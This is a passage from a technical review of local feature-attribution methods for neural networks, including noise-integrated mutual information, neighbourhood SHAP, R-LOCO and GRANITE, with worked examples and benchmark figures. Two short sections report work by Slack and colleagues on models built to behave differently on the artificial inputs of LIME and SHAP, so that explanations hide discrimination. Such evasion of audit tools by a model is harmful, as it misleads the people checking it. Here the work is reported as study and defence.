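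To include such large-scale differences, Laquitaine and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the input:

X_γ = X + √γ Z,

where Z is standard Gaussian noise and γ is the variance of the added noise. As γ increases from zero, the mutual information between the noisy input and the response falls from I(X;R) to zero. Adding up the losses along the way recovers the full mutual information. De Bruijn's identity, which relates changes in entropy to Fisher information, shows that the rate of loss is half the average Fisher information about the noisy input. In nats,

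I(X;R) = ½ ∫₀^∞ E[J(X_γ)] dγ.

Here J describes how the response depends on the noisy input X_γ, and if there are several features, it is the sum of one term Jᵢᵢ for each feature. The expectation still covers all inputs. Fixing the input at x and averaging only over the noise gives the local score:

I_local(x) = ½ ∫₀^∞ E[J(x + √γ Z)] dγ.

Averaging this over the data restores the mutual information. Keeping only the term Jᵢᵢ gives the score of feature i at x.

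For example, let X be a standard Gaussian and let R be X plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then J(X_γ) = 1/[(1 + γ)(1 + 2γ)] for every value of X_γ, and the integral gives ½ ln 2 nats, or 0.5 bits, at every input. Specific surprise also averages 0.5 bits, but it is 0.14 bits at x = 0 and 1.58 bits at x = 2. The response is equally sensitive at both points, so this difference comes from how unusual the input is.

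The proof of locality treats low and high noise separately. At low noise, the effect of a distant change shrinks exponentially with the square of its distance. At high noise, its total effect is at most a constant divided by the noise level at which the high-noise range begins. The score is therefore insensitive to distant changes, but it has no sharp boundary beyond which other inputs stop mattering.

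For images, the integral is too hard to compute directly. Laquitaine and colleagues estimate it with diffusion models, neural networks trained to remove noise from data. One model reconstructs the clean image from a noisy one, and a second does the same but also receives the neurons' response. A pixel scores highly when adding the response changes its reconstruction. Sampling the responses exactly would be too slow, so the method draws them from an approximate distribution based on the denoised image.

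### Experiments on neurons

Laquitaine and colleagues demonstrated locality with two tuning curves for a one-dimensional stimulus, one with a peak at −3 and the other with an additional peak at 6. The two curves' local scores converged far from the added peak, but the four older measures changed across the whole range of stimuli, including around the original peak.

Another simulation varied only the distribution of stimuli. The neuron's response was the stimulus plus noise, so it was equally sensitive everywhere. With Gaussian stimuli, the local score was constant. With stimuli clustered around −1 and 1, the score was highest at 0, where a small change in the stimulus has the greatest effect on which cluster an observer infers. A high local score can reflect the distribution of stimuli around an input as well as the neuron's sensitivity there.

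For images, the researchers simulated 49 neurons, each responding to a small patch of a handwritten digit. Fisher information produced blobs centred on these patches, while the local score was concentrated along the edges of the digit. They found a similar pattern in natural images, using a neural network model based on recordings from 41 retinal cells. Edges are plausible places for visual information, but the researchers had no known correct map of pixel scores to compare with. Computing the scores for one digit took about a minute on a consumer graphics card.

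They also altered one simulated neuron to respond to an additional patch on the opposite side of the image from the digit. The local score changed only near the digit and the altered patch, while specific surprise changed over a wider area. The tuning curves test the locality axiom more directly than this experiment does, because the axiom concerns distance between whole inputs rather than between pixels within an image.

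Azeglio and colleagues extended the local score to combinations of pixels and applied it to recordings from macaque visual areas V1 and V4. They fitted deep networks to predict the responses of the 50 most reliable neurons in each area. Predictions from the best of these networks had correlations with the recorded responses of 0.75 in V1 and 0.71 in V4. The image changes that contributed the most information were small and edge-like in V1, and broader in V4.

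To check whether these patterns came from the neurons or from the fitted networks, they compared two network architectures. Under the new measure, different architectures fitted to the same area agreed more closely than the same architecture fitted to different areas. Fisher information gave the opposite result, and its leading patterns looked like high-frequency noise. This is good evidence that averaging over noise makes the results depend less on the fitted model, though both architectures were image-recognition networks and may share some errors.

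### Applying the score to a trained network

The local score is finite only if the response is noisy. If the response in the Gaussian example has noise of standard deviation σ, the score is ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits, which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. A logit without noise therefore has an infinite local score, just as it has infinite mutual information with the input.

The relative scores of features can be more stable than the total. For Y = X₁ + 0.1X₂ with independent standard Gaussian features, the ratio of the local scores equals that of the squared weights, 100 to 1, at every level of output noise, but the ratio of the conditional global scores depends on the noise.

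The scores also depend on how distance between inputs is measured, because the method adds the same amount of noise to every feature. If Y = X₁ + X₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and both features are independent standard Gaussians, each feature scores 0.40 bits. If X₂ is then expressed in a unit ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and its weight becomes 0.1. The outputs and the total information are unchanged, but X₁ now scores 0.49 bits and X₂ scores 0.30. A common scale is natural for pixels, but for a table containing income and age, someone has to decide how many pounds of income are equivalent to a year of age.

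A model of the data is also necessary, which brings back the problem of association. Suppose the response is X₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and X₂ is an ignored feature whose correlation with X₁ is 0.8. X₂ receives about 0.11 bits of the 0.5 available, because it helps to predict X₁, and therefore the response, when noise obscures X₁. If the features are exact copies, each receives half the total.

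In the selector network, X₁ is independent of the output, so the fifth axiom as worded requires X₁ to score zero at every input, even though X₁ selects the branch. The formula gives X₁ a positive score because it evaluates X₁ together with the noisy values of X₂ and X₃. It guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that is independent of the response and the other features taken together. Requiring zero only in that case is more sensible for feature attribution, and it agrees with Amoukou and Brunel's standard.

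For the input (1, 1, 0), the formula also gives X₃ a positive score, though a smaller one than X₂'s. With enough noise, the value of X₁ is no longer clear and the input might belong to the branch that copies X₃, so X₃ affects the predicted output. The integral includes every noise level, from noise too small to switch the branch to noise that hides the input completely. A user who only wants to know what matters on the current branch would need to restrict the neighbourhood.

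Laquitaine and colleagues did not prove that their axioms allow only one score. Azeglio and colleagues later derived the extended measure uniquely, up to a constant factor, from requirements on how distances between stimuli shrink as noise increases. They assume that equal noise in every direction is appropriate, so their derivation does not determine which units to use.

Laquitaine and colleagues describe the closest application to artificial networks in this line of work, a method by Kong and colleagues (2024) that uses diffusion models to find the parts of an image most informative about its text prompt. One version computes pointwise information, and averaging it over responses gives specific surprise, which fails locality. The other version fails additivity. Both versions measure the association between images and text rather than explain a classifier's decision.

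Laquitaine and colleagues suggest using their score to find which inputs and features a deep network's units are sensitive to. They tested it only on models of neurons, as did Azeglio and colleagues, whose models were deep networks. An image classifier's class probabilities could supply the noisy response, but the method would also need a diffusion model that takes the predicted class into account.

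## What must be specified about an input's neighbourhood

Another way to obtain a local score is to keep the formula for mutual information and change the distribution over which it averages. A neighbourhood distribution, q(x′|x), supplies the prior information that Deng and colleagues require for this, by giving the probability of each alternative input x′ around the input x. If X′ follows this distribution and Y′ is the network's output for X′, the local score of feature i is

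I_q(X′ᵢ;Y′) = Σ q(x′ᵢ,y) log₂ [q(y|x′ᵢ) / q(y)].

Every probability in this formula, including the baseline q(y), comes from the neighbourhood. If q is the data distribution, the formula returns the global score. Conditional and Shapley scores have similar local versions.

If the neighbourhood contains only x itself, every feature scores zero. Each feature then has a single possible value, so q(y|x′ᵢ) equals q(y) and the logarithm of their ratio is 0. The scores are zero even if the network's output is random, because learning the value of a feature that never varies cannot reduce uncertainty about the output. Pointwise information can be nonzero for a single input only because its baseline comes from the whole data distribution.

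A useful neighbourhood must contain other inputs. Its definition must specify which features vary, how far they vary, whether they vary together as they do in real data, and how much noise the output has.

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, compute a score of this kind for medical data. Their method samples points uniformly from a ball around a patient's record and runs the model on each. The user chooses the ball's radius, the distance measure and the number of points. The method then uses the estimated mutual information between features and predictions to select features one at a time, usually stopping at five or fewer. When combined, small models built from the selected features agreed with a Parkinson's disease classifier about 4% more often than models built with LIME, a method that fits a linear model to randomly perturbed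 inputs. This comparison tests the small models and doesn't measure how accurate the scores are.

### Which features vary, and how far

In the loan model, the selector network's input (1, 1, 0) represents an employee with low debts and unsteady income. Suppose we compare this applicant only with other employees, so X₁ stays at 1 while X₂ and X₃ are independent fair bits. The output then always equals X₂, so X₂ scores 1 bit and X₃ scores 0. X₁ also scores 0, but only because we held it fixed. Regional methods restrict the neighbourhood in a similar way.

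To give X₁ a chance to score, we can let every bit vary by flipping each one independently with probability 0.1. The output is then 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives it an entropy of 0.680 bits. The scores follow from the entropy that remains when we know each feature:

- **X₁:** The output is 1 with probability 0.9 if X₁ = 1 and 0.1 if X₁ = 0. The remaining entropy is 0.469 bits in both cases, so X₁ scores 0.211.
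- **X₂:** The probabilities are 0.91 if X₂ = 1 and 0.01 if X₂ = 0. The remaining entropy averages 0.401 bits, so X₂ scores 0.279.
- **X₃:** The probabilities are 0.91 if X₃ = 1 and 0.81 if X₃ = 0. The remaining entropy averages 0.675 bits, so X₃ scores 0.005.

Other flip probabilities give different scores:

| Flip probability | X₁ (bits) | X₂ (bits) | X₃ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
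| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.061 | < 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.279 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.348 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.189 |

A flip probability of 0.5 makes all eight inputs equally likely, so the last row contains the global scores, including the zero for X₁. X₁ has a positive score in narrower neighbourhoods because X₂ is usually 1 and X₃ is usually 0 there. Switching X₁ from 1 to 0 therefore usually changes the output from 1 to 0.

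All three scores approach zero in very narrow neighbourhoods because the output hardly ever changes. A score of 0.06 bits in a narrow neighbourhood can therefore represent a stronger dependence than 0.14 bits in a wide one. The ranking also depends on the width, since X₃ scores far below X₁ in narrow neighbourhoods but above it globally. The right width depends on the purpose. Someone concerned about small errors in the input needs a narrower neighbourhood than someone comparing an applicant with a broad group of similar people.

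### Whether features vary together

Changing features independently breaks the relationships between them. Suppose the network's output is X₁ plus noise, so it ignores X₂. In the neighbourhood, let both features be Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the noise. X₁ scores 0.5 bits. X₂ scores 0 if the two features vary independently, but 0.28 bits if they have a correlation of 0.8.

Varying the features independently separates those the network uses from those that are only associated with them, but it may give the network combinations of values that never occur in the data.

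### Small neighbourhoods and gradients

Near most inputs, a network's output is approximately linear. Let gᵢ be its slope with respect to feature i; the list of slopes is the gradient. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance s² to every feature, and Gaussian noise with variance t² to the output. The variance of the output is then

s²(g₁² + … + g_d²) + t².

Knowing feature i removes its contribution, s²gᵢ², from this variance. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the local score is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances:

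I_q(X′ᵢ;Y′) = ½ log [1 + s²gᵢ² / (s² Σ_{j≠i} gⱼ² + t²)].

Gradient saliency scores each feature by |gᵢ|, the absolute slope of the output with respect to that feature. If all features have the same input noise level s, the local mutual information score ranks them in the same order, because a steeper slope increases a feature's share of the output's variance. When s is much smaller than the output noise t, the local score is approximately s²gᵢ²/(2t²) nats, so it is proportional to the square of the saliency. Slopes of 3 and 1 then produce scores in a ratio of about 9 to 1. If each feature has its own noise level sᵢ, the score depends on sᵢgᵢ instead of the slope alone.

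Without output noise, s cancels from the formula, so slopes of 3 and 1 give scores of 1.66 and 0.08 bits however narrow the neighbourhood is, even though a neighbourhood containing only x gives zero. This happens because an output with unlimited precision reflects even the smallest change in the input. The output noise therefore determines how large a change in the output must be to matter.

If the selector network's inputs can take any real value, its gradient at (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0). The small-neighbourhood formula then gives X₁ and X₂ equal scores and X₃ a score of zero, which is close to the result for a flip probability of 0.01.

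Very small neighbourhoods also share the weaknesses of gradients. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so saliency makes the feature look almost irrelevant there, a problem known as saturation. The squared slope, which determines the local score, is about 22,000 times smaller at x = 1 than at x = 0. A neighbourhood wide enough to include smaller values of x would reveal the output's dependence on x.

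SmoothGrad, another attribution method, averages the gradient over Gaussian noise around the input. Sarpong and Commey show that if the average keeps the gradients' signs, it is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Mutual information can detect dependence that this average misses. For example, if the output peaks at x and falls equally on both sides, the positive and negative gradients cancel, but the feature still predicts the output.

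In a ReLU network, gradients can also change abruptly where two linear regions meet, so a tiny change to the input can alter the attribution while barely changing the prediction. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that an otherwise uninformative explanation can become informative if the gradient is known to be stable throughout a neighbourhood. It therefore helps to state the neighbourhood's radius even for a gradient explanation.

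### Noise, real data and generative models

The neighbouring inputs can come from random noise, from real data or from a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values. For the selector network, all three can give exactly the same neighbourhood:

- **Noise:** flip each bit with probability 0.1.
- **Real data:** weight all eight rows of the table by their similarity to (1, 1, 0), dividing the weight by nine for each bit that differs.
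- **Generative model:** hide each bit with probability 0.2 and redraw it from its distribution given the other bits.

They agree because the bits are independent. When features depend on one another, each source produces a different neighbourhood and has its own weakness.

Noise is easy to generate at any width, but it can create unrealistic inputs, on which the network's behaviour may be arbitrary. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. If an attribution method replaces pixels with black, its explanation for a real photograph of a dog may largely reflect this quirk. Developers can also exploit this problem to deceive people. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on real data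 but behaved differently on the artificial inputs used by LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, so that the explanations hid the discrimination.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proves that a related problem, poor calibration on perturbed inputs, can distort local explanations. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. Good calibration on ordinary data is therefore not enough if the explanation uses noisy inputs.

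In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often unrealistic inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden bit. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. A model learned to identify these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank the first five features highest.

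Frye and colleagues first computed Shapley values by combining features from different data points as if they were independent. A quarter of these explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level in the data and two thirds at the highest, because mixing data points created outliers. They got far fewer errors when they drew the missing features from their exact distribution given the known ones. This is strong evidence for preserving relationships between features when those relationships are what the model detects. However, the exact distribution is rarely available for real data.

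Weighting real inputs by their similarity to x avoids artificial inputs, but there may be too few neighbours. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applicants and 20 independent yes-or-no columns, each equally likely to be yes or no. On average, only about two other applicants will match a given applicant on at least 18 columns, which is far too few to estimate mutual information. Widening the neighbourhood adds examples but brings the result closer to the global score.

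The measure of similarity matters too. MAPLE, a method that Sarpong and Commey discuss, fits a linear model to training points, weighting each by how similarly a set of decision trees treats it and the input being explained. Two applicants can then count as neighbours even if their incomes differ widely, provided the difference has little effect on the prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that locality is a modelling assumption, not just a matter of geometry.

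A generative model can supply as many neighbours as needed by filling in hidden features to fit the visible ones, but the model may be wrong. A Gaussian model of income, for example, could generate negative incomes. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compares ways of estimating Shapley values on simulated data for which the true values can be calculated. Methods that assumed Gaussian or nearly Gaussian features did very well when the eight features were Gaussian, but became notably less accurate when the data came from the Burr distribution instead. With real data, the true values are usually unknown, so they can't be used to detect such a failure.

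Even with an accurate generative model, an attribution method can still credit associated features that the network doesn't use. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then retrained it to reduce its dependence on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Shapley values that treated features as independent gave sex a score of zero in the retrained version. Shapley values that preserved the relationships between features gave similar explanations for both versions, because other features still carried information about sex. As with the postcode in the loan example, this credit is wanted only if the question is which features are associated with the prediction, rather than which ones the network uses.

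### Local path integration

Attribution methods that compare the input with a reference require a similar choice of neighbourhood. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the input x. It averages the slope of the network's output with respect to each feature along the line, then multiplies this average by the feature's change from the reference to x. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the two ends.

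Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, show how a distant reference can produce misleading attributions. Their example function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. At both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), the slope is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). x₂ scores higher at (1.5, 1.5) because most of the path to that point lies in the region where x₂ has the larger slope.

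Yang and colleagues solve this by choosing references near the input. If the path stays within one linear region, each score is the local slope multiplied by the feature's change. The scores have the expected ratio of 3 to 1 when both features change by the same amount, but unequal changes can still reverse the ranking. The local mutual information score avoids this dependence on the reference by giving both features the same noise variance.

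For images, Yang and colleagues use real training images as references. They group the images by the network's logits and take references from the group that contains the input. They tested this method, called local path integration, on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the output falls. In an insertion test, the experimenter adds the most important pixels to an uninformative image and records how quickly the output rises. The scores for ResNet-34, an image classifier, were:

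| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Local path integration | 0.547 | 0.257 |
| References from all training images | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Black reference | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Gradient alone | 0.487 | 0.175 |

Local references gave a modest improvement on the insertion test but almost none on the deletion test, where the gradient alone did much better. The neighbourhoods were also very broad, because Yang and colleagues used only seven groups for this network, averaging about 140 classes each. Images in the same group may look quite different and lie in different linear regions, so the experiment does not test the small neighbourhoods in the paper's mathematical example.

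### Recent distribution-based methods

In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) use a sequence of neighbourhoods instead of relying on one width. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad distribution, gradually concentrates it around the input, and divides the resulting change in the network's average output among the features. The scores can be positive or negative because they measure changes in the average output, not mutual information.

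For images, Reveal-IG starts with Gaussian noise and narrows it until each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 around its actual value on the normalised scale. An adaptive version stops at the largest noise level that preserves at least 95% of the predicted class's logit. For tables, Reveal-IG reweights the real values in each column towards the value in the input. Because it does this separately for each column, it can produce combinations of real values that don't occur in the data. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that the image and table versions both ignore correlations.

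The pixels of 1,000 ImageNet photographs were ranked by positive evidence for the class, and each method's score was its insertion score minus its deletion score. For a ResNet-50 classifier, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 and the next-best method 0.104. When the ranking ignored signs, Reveal-IG scored 0.196, slightly below the best result of 0.199. Its advantage therefore came mainly from distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it. On three tabular data sets the results were mixed, although its explanations were among the most stable under small changes to the input. Each tabular explanation took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for several alternatives.

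More realistic references do not always improve results. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined methods that use generative models to choose both a reference image and a path from it to the input, testing the two choices separately on three image data sets and two classifiers. A straight path from a single image of Gaussian noise matched or outperformed the generative methods. Giving each image a reference generated for another image even improved deletion scores. The best method overall averaged results from several independent noise images and ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

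These results are compatible with those of Frye and colleagues. Kavak and Wachinger compared complete reference images, while Frye and colleagues filled in missing features to match the known ones. Frye and colleagues also tested against a known correct explanation, whereas deletion and insertion scores depend on the network's response to altered images. Together, the studies suggest that generative models are most useful when the relationships between features matter to the explanation, and that any gain needs checking against simple noise.

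Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, require explanations to come from unmodified data rather than artificial inputs. For each feature separately, their method, DFAX, measures how common the input's value is among data points that the model assigns to the same class, then subtracts how common it is among the rest. DFAX uses the whole data set because Li and Ting consider relying on a small local subset a limitation.

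For the selector network at (1, 1, 0), DFAX gives X₁ a score of 0, X₂ a score of 0.5 and X₃ a score of −0.5. These scores have the same signs as the pointwise information scores and the same main fault, which is that X₃ receives a large score even though changing it would not affect the output. Because DFAX needs only the model's existing predictions, it never tests what happens when a feature changes. It describes which values are typical of a class rather than which ones determine the prediction for a particular input.

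DFAX nevertheless ranked first or second on nine of ten data sets in deletion and insertion tests. Its average insertion score was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the best existing method. One likely reason is that these tests replace features with random values. When most of an input is random, the prediction is best restored by features that indicate the class across many different inputs, which DFAX tends to score highly.

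## Neighbourhood and regional scores on data with known answers

DFAX did well on deletion and insertion tests even though it credits features that have no effect on the prediction being explained. Artificial functions with known formulas allow a stricter test. Most of the methods tested this way use Shapley values or prediction error, not mutual information. The results are still relevant to mutual information because these methods also have to turn an average over the data into a score for one input.

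### LIME and SHAP as baselines

Researchers usually compare new local methods with LIME and SHAP. LIME generates altered copies z of the input x, runs the model f on them, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one. Sarpong and Commey write the quantity that g minimises as

Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The weight π_x(z) is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The slopes of g are the scores.

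SHAP computes Shapley values for the model's average output rather than for information, using values from the data set for features not yet revealed. The scores add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output.

For the selector network's input (1, 1, 0), changing X₃ has no effect on the output, but both methods give it a score:

- **SHAP** gives X₁, X₂ and X₃ scores of 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125. X₃ gets its score from the orders in which it comes before X₁. While X₁ is unknown, half of the substituted inputs are on the branch that copies X₃, so revealing that X₃ is 0 lowers the average output.
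- **LIME** gives slopes of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 if its weighted copies follow the neighbourhood that flips each bit with probability 0.1. The slope for X₃ equals the probability that X₁ flips and moves the copy to the other branch.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that SHAP has this problem even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Their proof covers piecewise linear functions whose regions are boxes, with each side set by a limit on one feature. One example equals X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is at most 0 and X₃ + X₄ otherwise, with all features independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For an input with negative X₆, SHAP scores X₁ and X₂ at three quarters of their values, and X₃ and X₄ at a quarter of theirs.

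The function never uses X₅, and exact SHAP gives it a score of zero. The fault is therefore limited to features that matter for other inputs. Someone asking why an output differs from the population average might accept some credit for X₃, since X₆ could have been positive, but someone asking which features produced this output would not. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a more serious fault, that SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. It adds that SHAP software worsens the problem by approximating the Shapley values.

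### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep SHAP's procedure but draw the unrevealed values mainly from data points near x. They weight each data point by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between its unrevealed features and those of x, and σ is the kernel width.

One example is a function of two independent standard Gaussian features, x₁ and x₂. Its output is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ = 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ rises above 0. A local score for x₁ should be largest near x₁ = 0, where a small change in x₁ can cause this jump.

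LIME and SHAP both give x₁ a constant score on each side. The exact SHAP score is 3.75 on the right and −3.75 on the left, because SHAP compares the input with the whole population. The standard version of LIME for tabular data divides each feature into ranges and gives the same explanation to any two inputs whose features all fall in the same ranges.

The scores that Neighbourhood SHAP gives x₁ depend on the kernel width:

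| Kernel width | Score at x₁ = 0.1 | Score at x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.31 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 2.62 |
| Unlimited (SHAP) | 3.75 | 3.75 |

With a width of 0.5, the scores clearly distinguish the input near the boundary from the distant one. With a width of 2, the scores largely return to the global average. With a width of 0.1, even the input near the boundary has a small score, because few of its neighbours are on the other side. As the width approaches zero, so do all the scores, as with local mutual information.

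Fitting a straight line to nearby points causes a different error. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that for x₁ between −0.4 and 0, a local linear model gives x₂ a positive score, even though increasing x₂ lowers the output there. This happens because the line is fitted to points from both sides of the boundary. Neighbourhood SHAP gives x₂ a negative score everywhere to the left of the boundary.

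Another option, Smoothed SHAP, averages the ordinary SHAP scores of nearby inputs. At a width of 0.5, it gives x₁ a score of 0.67 at x₁ = 0.1 and 3.18 at x₁ = 1, the reverse of the order we want. Near the boundary, positive scores from the right cancel negative scores from the left, so averaging global scores over a neighbourhood doesn't make them local. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Smoothed SHAP for other purposes, such as explaining predictions from features measured with error.

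They also used data on criminal defendants to test Neighbourhood SHAP on a deceptive model of the kind Slack and colleagues built. The model predicts reoffending from race alone for inputs that look real and from an unrelated column for the rest, so the correct explanation for real defendants is race. Across ten defendants, Neighbourhood SHAP with a width of 0.5 gave the unrelated column no credit and gave race a larger share than SHAP did. The test was small, but it supports the idea that nearby reference values produce fewer unrealistic inputs.

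### R-LOCO: regions with similar importance

Amoukou and Brunel replace the ball around an input with a region of inputs for which the same features matter. Their method, R-LOCO, builds on a global score called LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures how much worse predictions become without a feature. R-LOCO has four steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the output from all the features, and one further model for each feature that leaves that feature out.
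2. For each data point, list how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. Group data points with similar lists.
4. Average the lists within each group, and use the result as the score for every input in the group.

A new input joins the group whose members have the smallest total distance from it. This rule favours small groups because it adds the distances instead of averaging them. R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, not access to the original model.

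R-LOCO is closely related to mutual information. If it measured prediction quality by the logarithm of the predicted probability, and its models were exact, its entry for feature i would be log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y|x₋ᵢ)], the conditional version of pointwise information. For the selector network, averaging this entry over the inputs with X₁ = 1 gives X₁, X₂ and X₃ scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 bits. Amoukou and Brunel analysed the switch function using squared error, so their results don't directly test this version. Sengupta and colleagues also caution that a regional change in prediction error and conditional information are different quantities and may rank features differently.

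Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three functions of independent features, with 50 runs in total:

- **Function 1** is the six-feature function described above, with X₆ as the switch.
- **Function 2** has ten features, and X₁₀ switches it between X₁ + X₂² + √|X₃| and X₄ + X₅² + √|X₆|.
- **Function 3** is the sum of two terms. Each term is one of two products of features, and a separate switch chooses between them.

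If k features produced an output, the test counts how many of them are among the method's k highest-scoring features. It leaves out the switches. The percentages found were:

| Method | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO grouping by input values | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| LOCO (global) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
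| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |

Choosing at random from all the features except the switches, including any that the formula never uses, would find 40%, 33% and 50% on the three functions. R-LOCO does much better on the first two and modestly better on the third. Its results with the true regions show that most of its errors come from finding the regions, not from scoring features within them.

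SHAP's reported score of 41% on function 1 is close to chance and hard to explain. Exact SHAP gives the active features three quarters of their values and the inactive ones a quarter, which should put about 80% of the active features in the top two. Amoukou and Brunel's theorem therefore cannot explain the low score. R-LOCO's advantage over exact SHAP on this function is probably closer to 17 percentage points than to the 56 implied by the reported scores.

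Grouping by importance works better than grouping by input values because it ignores variation that doesn't affect the explanation. In function 1, the average list is (⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0, ⅓) for inputs with negative X₆ and (0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, 0, ⅓) for the others. The input values differ systematically between the two groups only in X₆, and variation in the other five features obscures this difference. If a group contains some inputs from another region, the error in its scores grows in proportion to their share.

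Amoukou and Brunel also give an example in which R-LOCO cannot find the regions. If the output is X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when it is negative, leaving out either feature produces the same squared error on both sides. The importance scores are still correct, since both features matter equally in both regions, but they don't show that the effect of X₂ changes direction. Adding the signed errors to the lists lets R-LOCO separate the two regions.

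### GRANITE: regions where methods agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, choose regions in which different attribution methods give similar scores. They trace disagreement between methods to two causes: interactions between features and dependence between features. Their example is

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄,

where X₂ and X₃ are each either −1 or 1, and X₄ tends to be close to X₃.

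If X₁ is the only feature we know, its average effect is zero, because X₂ is equally likely to make it positive or negative. If we know the other features, the effect of X₁ is 3x₁x₂. Herbinger and colleagues call these the pure effect and the full effect, and they correspond to the marginal and conditional scores for mutual information. When X₂ = 1, both effects are 3x₁, and when X₂ = −1, both are −3x₁. Splitting the data by X₂ therefore makes the two effects of X₁ equal. Splitting by X₃ similarly removes the difference in how much of X₃'s effect is credited to X₄.

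GRANITE finds regions with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data at a value of one feature. At each step it recalculates both kinds of score on either side of every candidate split and chooses the split that leaves the least disagreement. It stops at a maximum depth or when a region would contain too few data points (20 by default), then removes splits that barely reduced the disagreement.

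Herbinger and colleagues checked this on 2,000 samples from a function equal to X₁ + 0.7X₁X₂ when X₃ is at least 0, and −X₁ + 0.7X₁X₄ otherwise. They allowed interactions between at most two features. GRANITE split the data at X₃ = 0 and recovered both formulas, though this was an easy case because one split was enough.

Herbinger and colleagues also applied GRANITE to models of bicycle rentals, for which no correct answer is known. For a neural network, using two regions reduced the disagreement between full and pure local effects to 26% of its original level. Trees with up to four regions reduced it to 10%, and trees with up to eight reduced it to 3%. These figures come from data not used to find the regions. Two other types of model gave similar results.

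Agreement between methods doesn't prove their scores are correct. If a region contained only one input, both methods would agree perfectly because they would score every feature zero. In the selector network, GRANITE would split the data by X₁. X₁ would then score zero in both regions because it no longer varies, whereas the information version of R-LOCO gives it 0.5 bits by comparing each region with the whole data set. Users of GRANITE therefore need to see the rule that defines the region as well as the scores. Amoukou and Brunel's test would not detect this difference because it leaves out the switches.

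### Local model class reliance

Even within a suitable region, several models may predict equally well while using different features. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a model's reliance on a feature as the increase in its prediction error when random values replace the feature. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines model class reliance as the range of this reliance among all models that perform well.

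Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, calculate a local version of this range, ℓ-MCR. They look for a neighbourhood of the input where the model or the data behave stably, then consider all the linear models that are nearly optimal there. They prove that the neighbourhood search is consistent, meaning it becomes reliable as the data grow. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, ℓ-MCR found local patterns that global methods missed.

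When features duplicate one another, a range shows uncertainty that a single score would hide. If two features are exact copies within the neighbourhood, a linear model can rely on either, so the range for each runs from no reliance to full reliance. But the linear models are substitutes for the network, so the range cannot show which copy the network uses.

### Choosing the size of a neighbourhood

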